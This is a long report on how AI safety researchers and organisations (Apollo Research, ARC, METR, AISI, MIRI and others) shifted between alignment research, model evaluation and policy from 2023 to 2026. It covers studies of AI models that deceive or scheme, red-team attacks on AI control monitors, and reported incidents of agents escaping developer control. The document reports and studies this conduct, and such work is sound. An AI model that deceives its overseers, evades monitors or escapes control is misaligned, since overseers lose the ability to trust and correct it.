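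The essay answers a worry that publishing test results would speed up AI. Christiano worried less about results that mainly help people build better agents, meaning models that carry out tasks step by step, because people can follow and check the steps. Speeding up agents might also cost little time in the end. He guessed that gaining a day of AI progress this way would slow progress by about half a day later, because someone would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much to safety researchers as a day now. If *r* is the fraction of a day regained and *v* is the relative value of a later day, the net effect in present-day units is

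$$rv - 1$$

With *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the result is zero. Christiano was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, which give results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, and he thought *v* might be higher still for policy work. He also counted the benefit of better-informed companies and governments, and made a "wild guess" that it was five to ten times the harm from any acceleration. The conclusion depends mostly on that guess, and he admitted that this benefit was hard to quantify.

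### Apollo Research and the decline of its interpretability work

Apollo Research, which started in London in May 2023, was more specialised because its founders were worried about models that appear aligned but are not, and that conceal this from their overseers. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues (2023) called detecting such deception the most important and tractable step towards dealing with it. They expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually have to examine the models' internals. But interpretability did not yet work well enough on the best models, so they set up an interpretability group and a behavioural group and planned to combine the results later.

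The interpretability group worked on superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, making single neurons hard to read. It was trying one new method and one existing one, and wanted to scale up the experiments quickly so that it could drop whatever failed. The behavioural group planned to break deception into abilities it could test separately and more safely, such as having goals, reasoning about how to reach them, and understanding one's own situation. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's director, wrote in a comment that the team would first give a model a lot of help to deceive, then less and less, and then study which training methods made deception more likely.

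In *The First Year Of Apollo Research*, Apollo Research (2024) reported mostly negative results for its new interpretability method, which was meant to identify features that matter to a network's computation and interact with few others. The team had moved to large models before it was confident about toy ones, and had tried to build a whole framework in about nine months. It had also kept its interpretability work private for six months because it feared helping others make AI more capable, and the lack of outside feedback hurt the work more than it had expected.

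Meanwhile, evaluators had found clients in government and industry. Apollo showed officials at the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that a language model under pressure can strategically deceive its user. The UK's AI Safety Institute then hired Apollo to help build tests for deception, and OpenAI had it look for weaknesses in a service for fine-tuning models. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo about $1.5 million to start up, and described it then as a new organisation focused on interpretability and detecting deception. For a separate grant of about $2.2 million, Open Philanthropy described it simply as an organisation that develops evaluations.

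The interpretability work continued into 2025. LessWrong's *Apollo Research (org)*, a list of posts about the organisation, includes a January 2025 post on a new method for splitting a network's parameters into understandable parts. But Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who had worked on sparse autoencoders, is now at the company Goodfire and still works on such methods, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. Stefan Heimersheim, another of Apollo's interpretability researchers, went to the nonprofit FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, according to the profile *Stefan Heimersheim*. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability.

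By then evaluation was also no longer Apollo's top priority. Apollo was putting more effort into what it calls the "Science of Scheming", research on whether and how future models will come to pursue hidden aims. It was studying, for instance, whether misalignment gets worse when developers use reinforcement learning on longer tasks. Apollo reasoned that nobody can predict what the next generation of models will do by evaluating today's. Evaluations still gave the researchers hypotheses and real examples to study.

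Apollo's founders cited no AGI forecast in 2023, and neither did the 2024 review. The review gives other reasons for the move towards evaluation: the main interpretability project had disappointed, governments and companies wanted tests, and money was tight enough that some staff and candidates took jobs in industry. In his summary of a later interview with Hobbhahn, Wiblin warns that researchers may have only one to three years to study scheming before models become too opaque. That is a reason to hurry, but it depends on models becoming harder to study and would apply even if AGI took longer.

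### Christiano and Irving join government institutes

In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. This was a large change from running a centre for theoretical research, although he had already helped to set up ARC Evals.

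Neither announcement gives his reasons, but the essay he had written the previous year makes the move less surprising. He expected governments to act largely on what they knew about AI's abilities, and thought a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier. These are good reasons to take a government job, but he had used them to defend publishing test results. He also didn't compare an old AGI forecast with a new one. Shorter timelines may have influenced him, but he left no public evidence that they did.

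In its first year, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, after the change of president, when the institute's future direction was unclear. That June, the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. A researcher who joins a government institute to influence AI within a few years risks an election changing the institute's purpose during that time.

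Christiano stayed on as an adviser and, according to his website, is again ARC's executive director. ARC now develops methods for analysing neural networks from the inside, so his move into government testing was neither permanent nor a rejection of theory. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of all matters concerning the company and all model evaluations.

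Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at the UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and officially started in April 2024. He described his time there in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). When he left DeepMind, he believed he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He thought most of the research he would have wanted to do belonged in AI companies, which had the best models and the most computing power.

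He now calls this "a bad take". Some work is easiest to do inside a company, such as experiments that need reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the best models. But Irving thinks that company safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that outside organisations can try others. He sees part of AISI's value as coming from being an independent research group that happens to be in a government.

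At first he spent roughly 80% of his technical advising on one narrow subject, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The other 20% covered everything from the statistics of evaluations to AI timelines. The proportions gradually reversed, and by the end he spent about 80% advising most of AISI's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and 20% on a different narrow subject, alignment.

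AISI's work had spread out because different risks needed different kinds of testing. Companies already had safeguards to stop people using models to make biological weapons, and AISI could try to break those safeguards. No company had safeguards for AI control, which means keeping a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned, so AISI's researchers had to simulate the defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for AI control. Irving considers alignment subtler still, and doesn't think any single approach is very likely to work.

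Irving says he joined AISI because technical safety research was progressing too slowly, coordination between AI developers and society had too few resources, and governments had a huge part to play in that coordination. "Too slowly" suggests he had a deadline in mind, but he gives no date and doesn't report a change in his forecast. He was looking back after two years, though he also quotes what he wrote when he joined. He argued then that people avoid risky actions more easily when they have many safe and beneficial alternatives, and that AISI could provide more of them. Someone with a long timeline could make the same argument.

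He gained some of the influence he had hoped for within days of his arrival, when colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. He is now leaving AISI for family reasons. He plans to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research.

### Whether testing makes models safer

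Researchers who left alignment for evaluation stopped working on a solution so they could find out how urgently one was needed. Even a perfect test could show that a model is dangerous without showing its developers how to fix it. Apollo's founders acknowledged this, writing that their approach could not produce safe AGI alone and that the technical alignment problem "still needs to be solved". A reader of their announcement asked what should happen after a test finds a dangerous ability, and Sharkey agreed that the question was neglected.

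Evaluators reply that alignment researchers need a chance to learn from mistakes. If a test catches a deceptive model before it can do harm, developers can change the training and try again. Without such a test, they may have to get alignment right on the first attempt. Barnes also proposed using tests to judge alignment methods. Researchers would deliberately train a model to be deceptive, with some of its reasoning visible and some hidden. They would then ask a company to make the model honest using only the visible part. If the hidden reasoning remained deceptive, nobody should trust the company's method on a model whose aims are unknown.

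Tests restrain companies only if someone attaches consequences to the results. In September 2023 ARC Evals set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to particular precautions once its models reach specified levels of ability. By February 2025 METR's list of companies with published safety policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. How well such a policy works depends on whether the tests would detect the danger.

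In an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes acknowledged that she had no systematic way to rule out that some untried technique would make a model much more capable than it had seemed. She was somewhat reassured that, after METR tested GPT-4, the public had found fewer hidden abilities than the team had forecast. The tasks could also misrepresent ability. An Anthropic engineer scored nothing on one of them after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes the companies' own tests more harshly, arguing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, should count as evidence of safety.

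By early 2025 Barnes thought companies put too much emphasis on testing models just before release. By then a company has already spent a lot of money on the model, its staff want to use it, and someone could steal it. She wanted companies to decide before a large training run whether their precautions would be ready for the resulting model. She even suggested that testing before release could do harm if it delayed the release, because outsiders would have less chance to see what the company had built and object to its building something stronger.

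Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 is one of the clearer cases of testing affecting a release. Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections for the model, called AI Safety Level 3. Ho and Berg explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that this level is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pandemic viruses. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, which was enough under its policy to activate the protections.

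Apollo's founders had hoped for something like this in 2023, when they wrote that developers should have to show their models are not dangerous. The tests changed the conditions of the release but did not stop it. The new protections addressed theft and misuse by people rather than the model's own aims.

METR has since begun testing some of the safeguards against misaligned models directly. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities both times. A company can fix a gap in its monitoring much sooner than it can solve alignment, so these tests can reduce the danger from a misaligned model even while nobody knows how to align it.

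## MIRI's move from research to policy and public communication, 2023 to 2026

MIRI's leaders came to want governments to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, whereas evaluators hope that companies or governments will hold such a model back once tests show the danger. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication now came before the alignment research that had occupied it for most of two decades. Its leaders published their reasons within about a year of the change, along with a poll of MIRI's researchers on when AGI would arrive, so this case is better documented than most of the others.

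### MIRI before 2023

MIRI had changed course several times already. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 its staff mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and threats to humanity's survival. Agent foundations became its main work in 2013.

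In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort again, to a new set of alignment projects that needed much more engineering. Soares acknowledged in December 2020 that this programme had failed, and he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Over the next two years they looked for a better plan while supporting both this programme and agent foundations on a smaller scale.

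MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. By the end of 2022 it had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets, according to Roko, a forum user. MIRI had therefore begun to move away from research about two years before ChatGPT came out.

### The reasons for the new strategy

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change in the January 2024 strategy update. Until recently, he wrote, MIRI had seen more hope in a technical solution than in an international halt to AI development, because the obstacles to a halt were so obvious. MIRI's leaders now saw more hope in a halt, because they had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that governments would act.

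The first of these reasons is partly about timelines. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research could come too late, both because it was slow and because AGI might well be only a few years away. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that someone could build catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median forecast was 9 years until AGI. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person forecast 52.

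Bourgon gave no earlier poll to compare with this one, and he wrote that MIRI "already had short timelines" before the new models appeared. The slowness of alignment research probably mattered more to MIRI's move than shorter timelines did. In a written statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Bourgon said that solving alignment might plausibly take several generations of research. Someone who shared that view would have had little hope of alignment research succeeding in time, whether AGI was nine years away or 30. A shorter forecast would mainly make a halt more urgent.

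The second reason, that people were listening, has little to do with timelines. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. According to Harlan Stewart, who later took over MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senators invited Bourgon and 15 others to the December forum. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking them for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

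Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" follows much the same reasoning. When every option has a small chance of success, a modest change in one estimate can reorder them, and a year of unexpectedly good public reactions was enough to put policy work first. Bourgon also thought that if governments refused to act now, the groundwork might still be useful after a major AI disaster that people survived.

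ChatGPT therefore can't explain why MIRI scaled back its research, but it does help explain what MIRI did instead.

One staff member dissented in a footnote to the update. They agreed that a policy push could help in the short term but thought MIRI was stronger at research. They wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as a scientific basis for safety standards. They also thought persuading decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

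### "Shut it Down"

MIRI now put policy first, communication in support of it second, and research third. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the wrong hands. Failing that, it wanted governments to create an "off switch", the laws and technical controls they would need to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Research came last because MIRI's leaders doubted it would produce useful results in time without a halt.

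Yudkowsky and Soares did not want the halt to last forever, and said it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But they didn't think people at their present level of intelligence should attempt alignment at all. They wanted to use the time to make people smarter, for example by "uploading" (running a human mind on a computer), and leave the problem to those smarter people.

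In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published a communications strategy with the objective "Shut it Down". Its main audience was policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. She didn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and thought MIRI could succeed without them. But she wanted to keep talking to very technical audiences, because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

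Several people had told Duleba to be more diplomatic. She answered that plenty of organisations already took that approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, she believed that politicians would pass laws this drastic only if they understood that everyone would die otherwise, and that the usual bargaining would weaken a milder proposal until it was useless. She accepted that MIRI might receive fewer invitations in the short term because of its bluntness.

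Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, which follows the news. Someone might hear about MIRI on a talk show, read the book, and follow its staff on social media. The team started with rock content: a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference to go with it. It would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, which other groups were already doing. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous either, because demands on him already exceeded his time and energy.

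### The agent foundations team leaves

MIRI (2024) presented this strategy in its newsletter of 14 June 2024, where it also announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team. Its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity holds a project's money and handles its legal and financial affairs. MIRI already sponsored AI Impacts, which surveys machine-learning researchers, in this way. The leaders decided that a complete separation made the most sense.

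In a discussion of the newsletter, a MIRI employee explained that the leaders collectively didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee still thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI went on funding a small amount of other alignment research, so the judgement was specific to agent foundations. It was also not new, as the leaders had already moved their main effort elsewhere in 2017, when far fewer people in the field expected AGI soon.

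One supporter of the team at first thought MIRI was making a very bad mistake and drafted an open letter opposing it. The supporter argued that this sort of theory might be critical and should be ready when AI systems became able to help with the research. After talking to the researchers, the supporter decided not to publish the letter. An independent group could raise money and set its own agenda, which seemed healthier than staying in an organisation that had little hope in their work. The supporter spent some weeks looking for a fiscal sponsor. The researchers had not settled on a leader or a common agenda, and another commenter thought they shouldn't try to, because an umbrella organisation for individual researchers was a better place to start.

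Supporters later set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but the application raised relatively little. The researchers were still mostly applying for money separately, and the network was looking for someone to develop it so that it could better support the field. In 2025 the same fund offered MIRI a $1.6 million matching grant for its new work. The amounts are hard to compare without knowing what each applicant asked for, but MIRI clearly found it easier to fund advocacy than its former researchers did to fund theory.

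### A pause without research

The separation prompted the most serious objection to the new strategy, which was that MIRI was asking for a pause in AI development while letting go of researchers who might have used the extra time. One reader asked why MIRI would not at least act as the team's fiscal sponsor. Even if the plan was to wait for genetically enhanced "superbabies" to solve alignment, the reader wrote, it would be better to give them as much earlier work as possible.

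Another critic argued that the field should try to maximise the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights into alignment. If a pause adds *D* years and the field makes progress at a rate *r* per year, the gain from the pause is

$$G = rD$$

On this measure, ten extra years with research at a tenth of the usual rate are worth no more than one extra year at the full rate, and a pause with no useful research gains nothing. The critic thought that putting all effort into a pause made sense only if the pause would be nearly complete and indefinite, and could not see how that would happen.

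The MIRI employee replied that MIRI's main aims were to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation, in case that helped someone find a better idea. MIRI was also open to alignment work, including work that would be useful only if a halt came, as long as the project looked promising and suited MIRI. This answers part of the objection, since MIRI doesn't have to do the research itself. Hundreds of people elsewhere were working on alignment, so losing one small team hardly changed *r* for the whole field. The loss may have changed *r* substantially for agent foundations, which had few other employers. How much that matters depends on whether agent foundations was producing anything useful, which MIRI's leaders doubted.

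The formula also gives a year of research the same value whenever it happens. If alignment needs long serial work, as Soares had argued, it matters when that work starts. A commenter on the January update made a similar point about uploading, arguing that people should build up the research field before a pause that is likely to be short or fragile, so that it can use every month, but can wait until afterwards if the pause will be indefinite. MIRI was asking for an indefinite pause, so its choice was consistent with its plan, but that choice would look much worse if governments agreed to only two or three years.

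Other critics doubted that MIRI could do the new work. One reader pointed out that it had recruited people for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that policy and outreach need quite different skills. Duleba acknowledged that MIRI was new to this and probably making some mistakes. MIRI mostly hired new people. Hiring was slow because Duleba wanted candidates who wrote extremely well, argued validly and shared MIRI's outlook, and few did all three. A commenter complained that MIRI's end-of-2024 update gave hardly any details of its work that year. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year had gone into hiring and long projects, and agreed that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper call for funds the following year.

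One commenter predicted that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. MIRI had said in its update that it would keep investing in research, but this only partly answers the concern, because it had also said that such research would probably not succeed in time. The commenter offered no evidence that anyone had given up. Any such effect would be hard to detect, because AI companies were hiring alignment researchers over the same period.

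MIRI's strategy also depends on its being right about the danger, and some readers thought it wasn't. One of them put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% if there was no global pause. This reader complained that MIRI relied on analogies and informal arguments, and rarely made predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. A defender answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. Someone else replied that a forecast for 2100 normally comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, so it was fair to expect some intermediate predictions from MIRI's theory. Another reader brought up Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed from watching birds that people could fly, long before anyone could have explained how.

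On the practical side of this dispute, some readers wanted MIRI to spend its time on officials with no fixed opinion about AI, who would ask different questions from technical critics. Others warned that AI companies would call those critics as witnesses if Congress considered a halt. If AI researchers thought MIRI had lost the argument, some might also move to a country without a ban instead of changing careers.

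### Treaty drafts and a bestseller

MIRI began 2024 with two people in communications, Duleba and Rob Bensinger. Bensinger had done most of this work alone since 2014. By December 2025 the team had about seven people, or about five without Yudkowsky and Soares, whom the 2024 figure also leaves out.

The Technical Governance Team was new in 2024. It started with Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, and Peter Barnett, and planned to have five to eight members by the end of that year. The team set out to examine weaknesses in existing proposals, such as AI companies' responsible scaling policies, and to answer requests for comment from standards bodies and governments. This work is technical, but it concerns how governments could control AI development, for example by monitoring the chips that companies need for training, rather than how to make a model safe.

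The team set out its research agenda in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI. In one, governments regulate as lightly as they do now. In another, countries slow each other down through sabotage and the threat of it. The team judged that every scenario carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues then drafted an agreement for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would stop dangerous advances in AI's abilities but let people keep using current, safe applications.

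Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views. It also said that journalists were often polarised, with some calling the book essential and others dismissing it. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for the legal publication Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and thought its argument left important matters open.

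MIRI's published accounts give an idea of what all this cost:

| Year | Spending | Reserves at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.4 million | about $20 million (total assets) |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million (projected) |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (projected) | $10 million, before new donations |

For 2026, MIRI budgeted about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so it budgeted much less than $2.3 million for alignment. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

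MIRI's leaders had not known whether the people who paid for their alignment research would also pay for a campaign. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million in MIRI's first fundraiser in six years. A matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, against a target of $6 million. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. An anonymous donor then added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI said these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. The gifts and the $10 million it expected to have left at the end of 2025 would pay for about three years at the 2026 budget.

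### Whether the campaign changed opinion or policy

Most of the published evidence measures how many people MIRI reached, which is easier to count than how many changed their minds. MIRI (2026) thanked its own community for the book's success and said the book might never have made the bestseller list without their help, so the sales figures include some buyers who already agreed with MIRI.

Duleba wrote in 2024 that MIRI would try all the different channels because their effectiveness was hard to measure. At the end of 2025, MIRI was still planning to hire someone to find out which arguments and formats worked.

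There have been a few attempts to measure the effect of this communication. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of these dangers, tested how Yudkowsky's TIME article affected readers and described the numbers as pretty good. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions a survey of people's views on extinction risk before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard, and presents it as a sign that the talk had an effect. Such a comparison can show that a talk changed the audience's views, but these people had chosen to attend and may have returned to their earlier views a month later.

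The evidence on policymakers comes largely from MIRI itself. It reported that various members of Congress, whom it didn't name, had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. It also said that its conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier, but that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, says that the Washington officials who agreed with the authors lacked the power to do much unless many more officials, in the United States and abroad, joined them.

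In late 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify, and Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team was invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verifying an agreement on AI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. These events show that MIRI had gained access to policymakers, which it had largely lacked before 2023, but they don't show that anyone voted differently as a result.

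In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI and called for countries to work together on it, as they had on nuclear weapons, a position close to MIRI's. But seven months after the book came out, he also said that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. In June, as MIRI told its subscribers, Anthropic supported giving the world the ability to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI so that society and alignment research could catch up. This resembles the off switch that MIRI had been requesting since January 2024, though Anthropic had its own reasons for saying so and MIRI did not claim credit.

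By autumn 2026, MIRI was writing that the global conversation on AI had begun. It linked this to the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, to calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and to several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. In 2024, one of MIRI's critics had predicted that it would get what it wanted only after a "warning shot", an alarming accident that changed many minds at once, and that by then its advocacy might make little difference. The incidents were the kind of event the critic meant, and they make it much harder to tell how much of the new attention was due to MIRI. Bourgon gave MIRI's best answer at the start, that a government frightened by an accident will need a plan, and MIRI now has a draft agreement to offer.

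## Researchers who stayed with theory or returned to it, 2024 to 2026

Some researchers continued slow research even as forecasts shortened. John Wentworth, an independent theorist, kept to his seven-year plan after ChatGPT came out. He had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared concepts and methods, as established sciences do, and then progress much faster. By December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead" and thought most of the field was working on the wrong problems.

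### Wentworth's postmortem

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) accuses most researchers of "streetlighting", or choosing problems that are easy over problems that matter. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth linked to earlier essays to support the accusation and spent the post on why researchers would choose this way.

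Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Suppose Alice and Bob are new researchers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's problem of the thief and the camera. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He soon has some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most of the people who remain will be working on whatever produces visible results. Wentworth admitted that the easy problems might still be the right ones, since selection would favour them whether or not they were.

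He thought AI companies chose their advisers in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build AGI first will prefer the safety theory that is easiest to reconcile with racing, whether or not he is sincerely worried.

Selection didn't explain why even newcomers drift towards easy problems. Wentworth thought they flinch from the hard ones. A researcher sees that tampering with the sensors also corrupts the feedback she would use to train the model, can't think of where to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, and one justification Wentworth lists is that the easier work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problems. OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned something very similar.

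Alice's move from theory to governance resembles several real ones after 2022. In Wentworth's account, she would have left theory whether she expected AGI in 2030 or 2060. But Alice and Bob are invented, and Wentworth gave no count of actual careers, so his account is little more than a plausible alternative to timelines as an explanation for the real moves.

Wentworth mostly blamed recruitment. University effective altruism clubs had brought in fairly typical science undergraduates, but he thought the hard problems required roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He didn't mean that researchers needed a doctorate, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He wanted people with that level of skill to form a mostly separate community, and pointed to the theory conference ILIAD as a start.

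A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that the post got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer also thought that much of what the post called streetlighting was sensible, because people should work on problems they can solve. Another reviewer found the post insightful on a second reading, but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the whole problem. A third reader blamed MIRI's history, writing that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that anything resembling agent foundations was doomed.

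### Whether theory gets feedback

One critic was half-tempted to reverse the accusation and call theory the real streetlighting, because mathematics makes claims about future AI look more rigorous than they are. The critic argued that physicists make progress on hard problems partly because they can use experiments to find their mistakes. In string theory, where experiments are out of reach, physicists are still arguing about whether the work deserves funding. The critic also noted that the main ideas in agent foundations predated large language models and hardly changed when those models arrived.

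An agent foundations researcher wrote that he struggled to think how experiments would be relevant to his work, because there were no powerful agents to experiment on. A critic answered that existing models are easy to test and behave somewhat like agents. If a theory of agency explains nothing about these models or about people, the critic argued, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it for the first AGI.

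Defenders of theory pointed out that information theory, Turing machines and many of Galileo's concepts came from thinking rather than from new data, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic replied that scientists had gone on to test such ideas and throw out the bad ones. By then they disagreed largely about how long a theory can wait for its first test. Shorter timelines strengthen the critic's case, because a theory that gets its first serious test in 2040 can't help with an AGI built in 2030.

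Mathematics does provide one kind of feedback without experiments. When Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell published a proof in August 2025, two other researchers found an invalid step, and the result failed. But checking a proof can't show whether its assumptions fit a neural network. Wentworth's programme is easier to test in this way than most theory, because researchers can look inside existing models for the concepts it predicts. At least one reader who usually criticised agent foundations made an exception for it and wanted it funded.

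### Nesov's handoff argument

Even a theory that eventually gets good feedback may be too slow. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that this matters less than it seems, because people don't have to finish the research themselves. They can hand it over to AI. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems able to do alignment research will arrive while people can still direct them.
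2. Those systems will do useful work on the research they receive.
3. People can direct them better along a line of research that someone has already partly developed. Without one, people must rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.
4. Unfinished research is therefore valuable even if people alone would need decades to make it practical.

Nesov thought this applied most to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and AI control might be useful soon anyway. His argument didn't depend on long timelines being likely, and in an earlier exchange he had said it should hold even if AI takes off within two years.

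The earlier calculation, in which a project that misses AGI is worth nothing, then needs another term. Let *c* be the chance that capable AI researchers arrive while people control them, *t* the chance that their work is then trustworthy, and *g* the share of the finished theory's value that comes from the human head start. The unfinished work is worth

$$V = c \cdot t \cdot g$$

as a fraction of the finished theory. If *c* and *t* are each one half and *g* is 0.4, *V* is one tenth. Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter who disagreed with Nesov, also guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, though he gave no calculation. A tenfold loss would still leave theory ahead for someone who had thought it more than ten times as valuable as the quicker alternatives. Charbel-Raphaël was highly sceptical that it was, compared with work on current models or governance.

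Nesov counted any period as control if people were still effectively in charge or roughly aligned AI was trying to help, even if the AI would soon outgrow that state. One opponent in the discussion of Nesov's post thought that short timelines very likely meant everyone would die, and that safety research couldn't outpace work on AI's abilities even from an equal start. Nesov's argument needs only a short period of control, but a shorter period makes *c* smaller.

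People must also choose to spend the AI's time on theory. Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the most popular reply, expected AI agents to pursue only research that the leaders of AI companies respected, unless the agents could persuade those leaders otherwise. He advised theorists to build credibility with the companies, prepare to supervise AI agents, and put off engineering until it took little effort. Wentworth disagreed. He thought that because no company was far ahead of its rivals, at least one would sell access to a nearly state-of-the-art model, which outsiders could use for whatever they liked. Others answered that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling models that were too useful for cyberattacks. One added that if progress accelerated, being 90 days behind could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

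By 2026 Wentworth's assumption looked weaker. Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving started with colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, expected some of the best models to stay out of general use for significant periods. It thought an outside group might need to invest heavily in security before a company would share those models.

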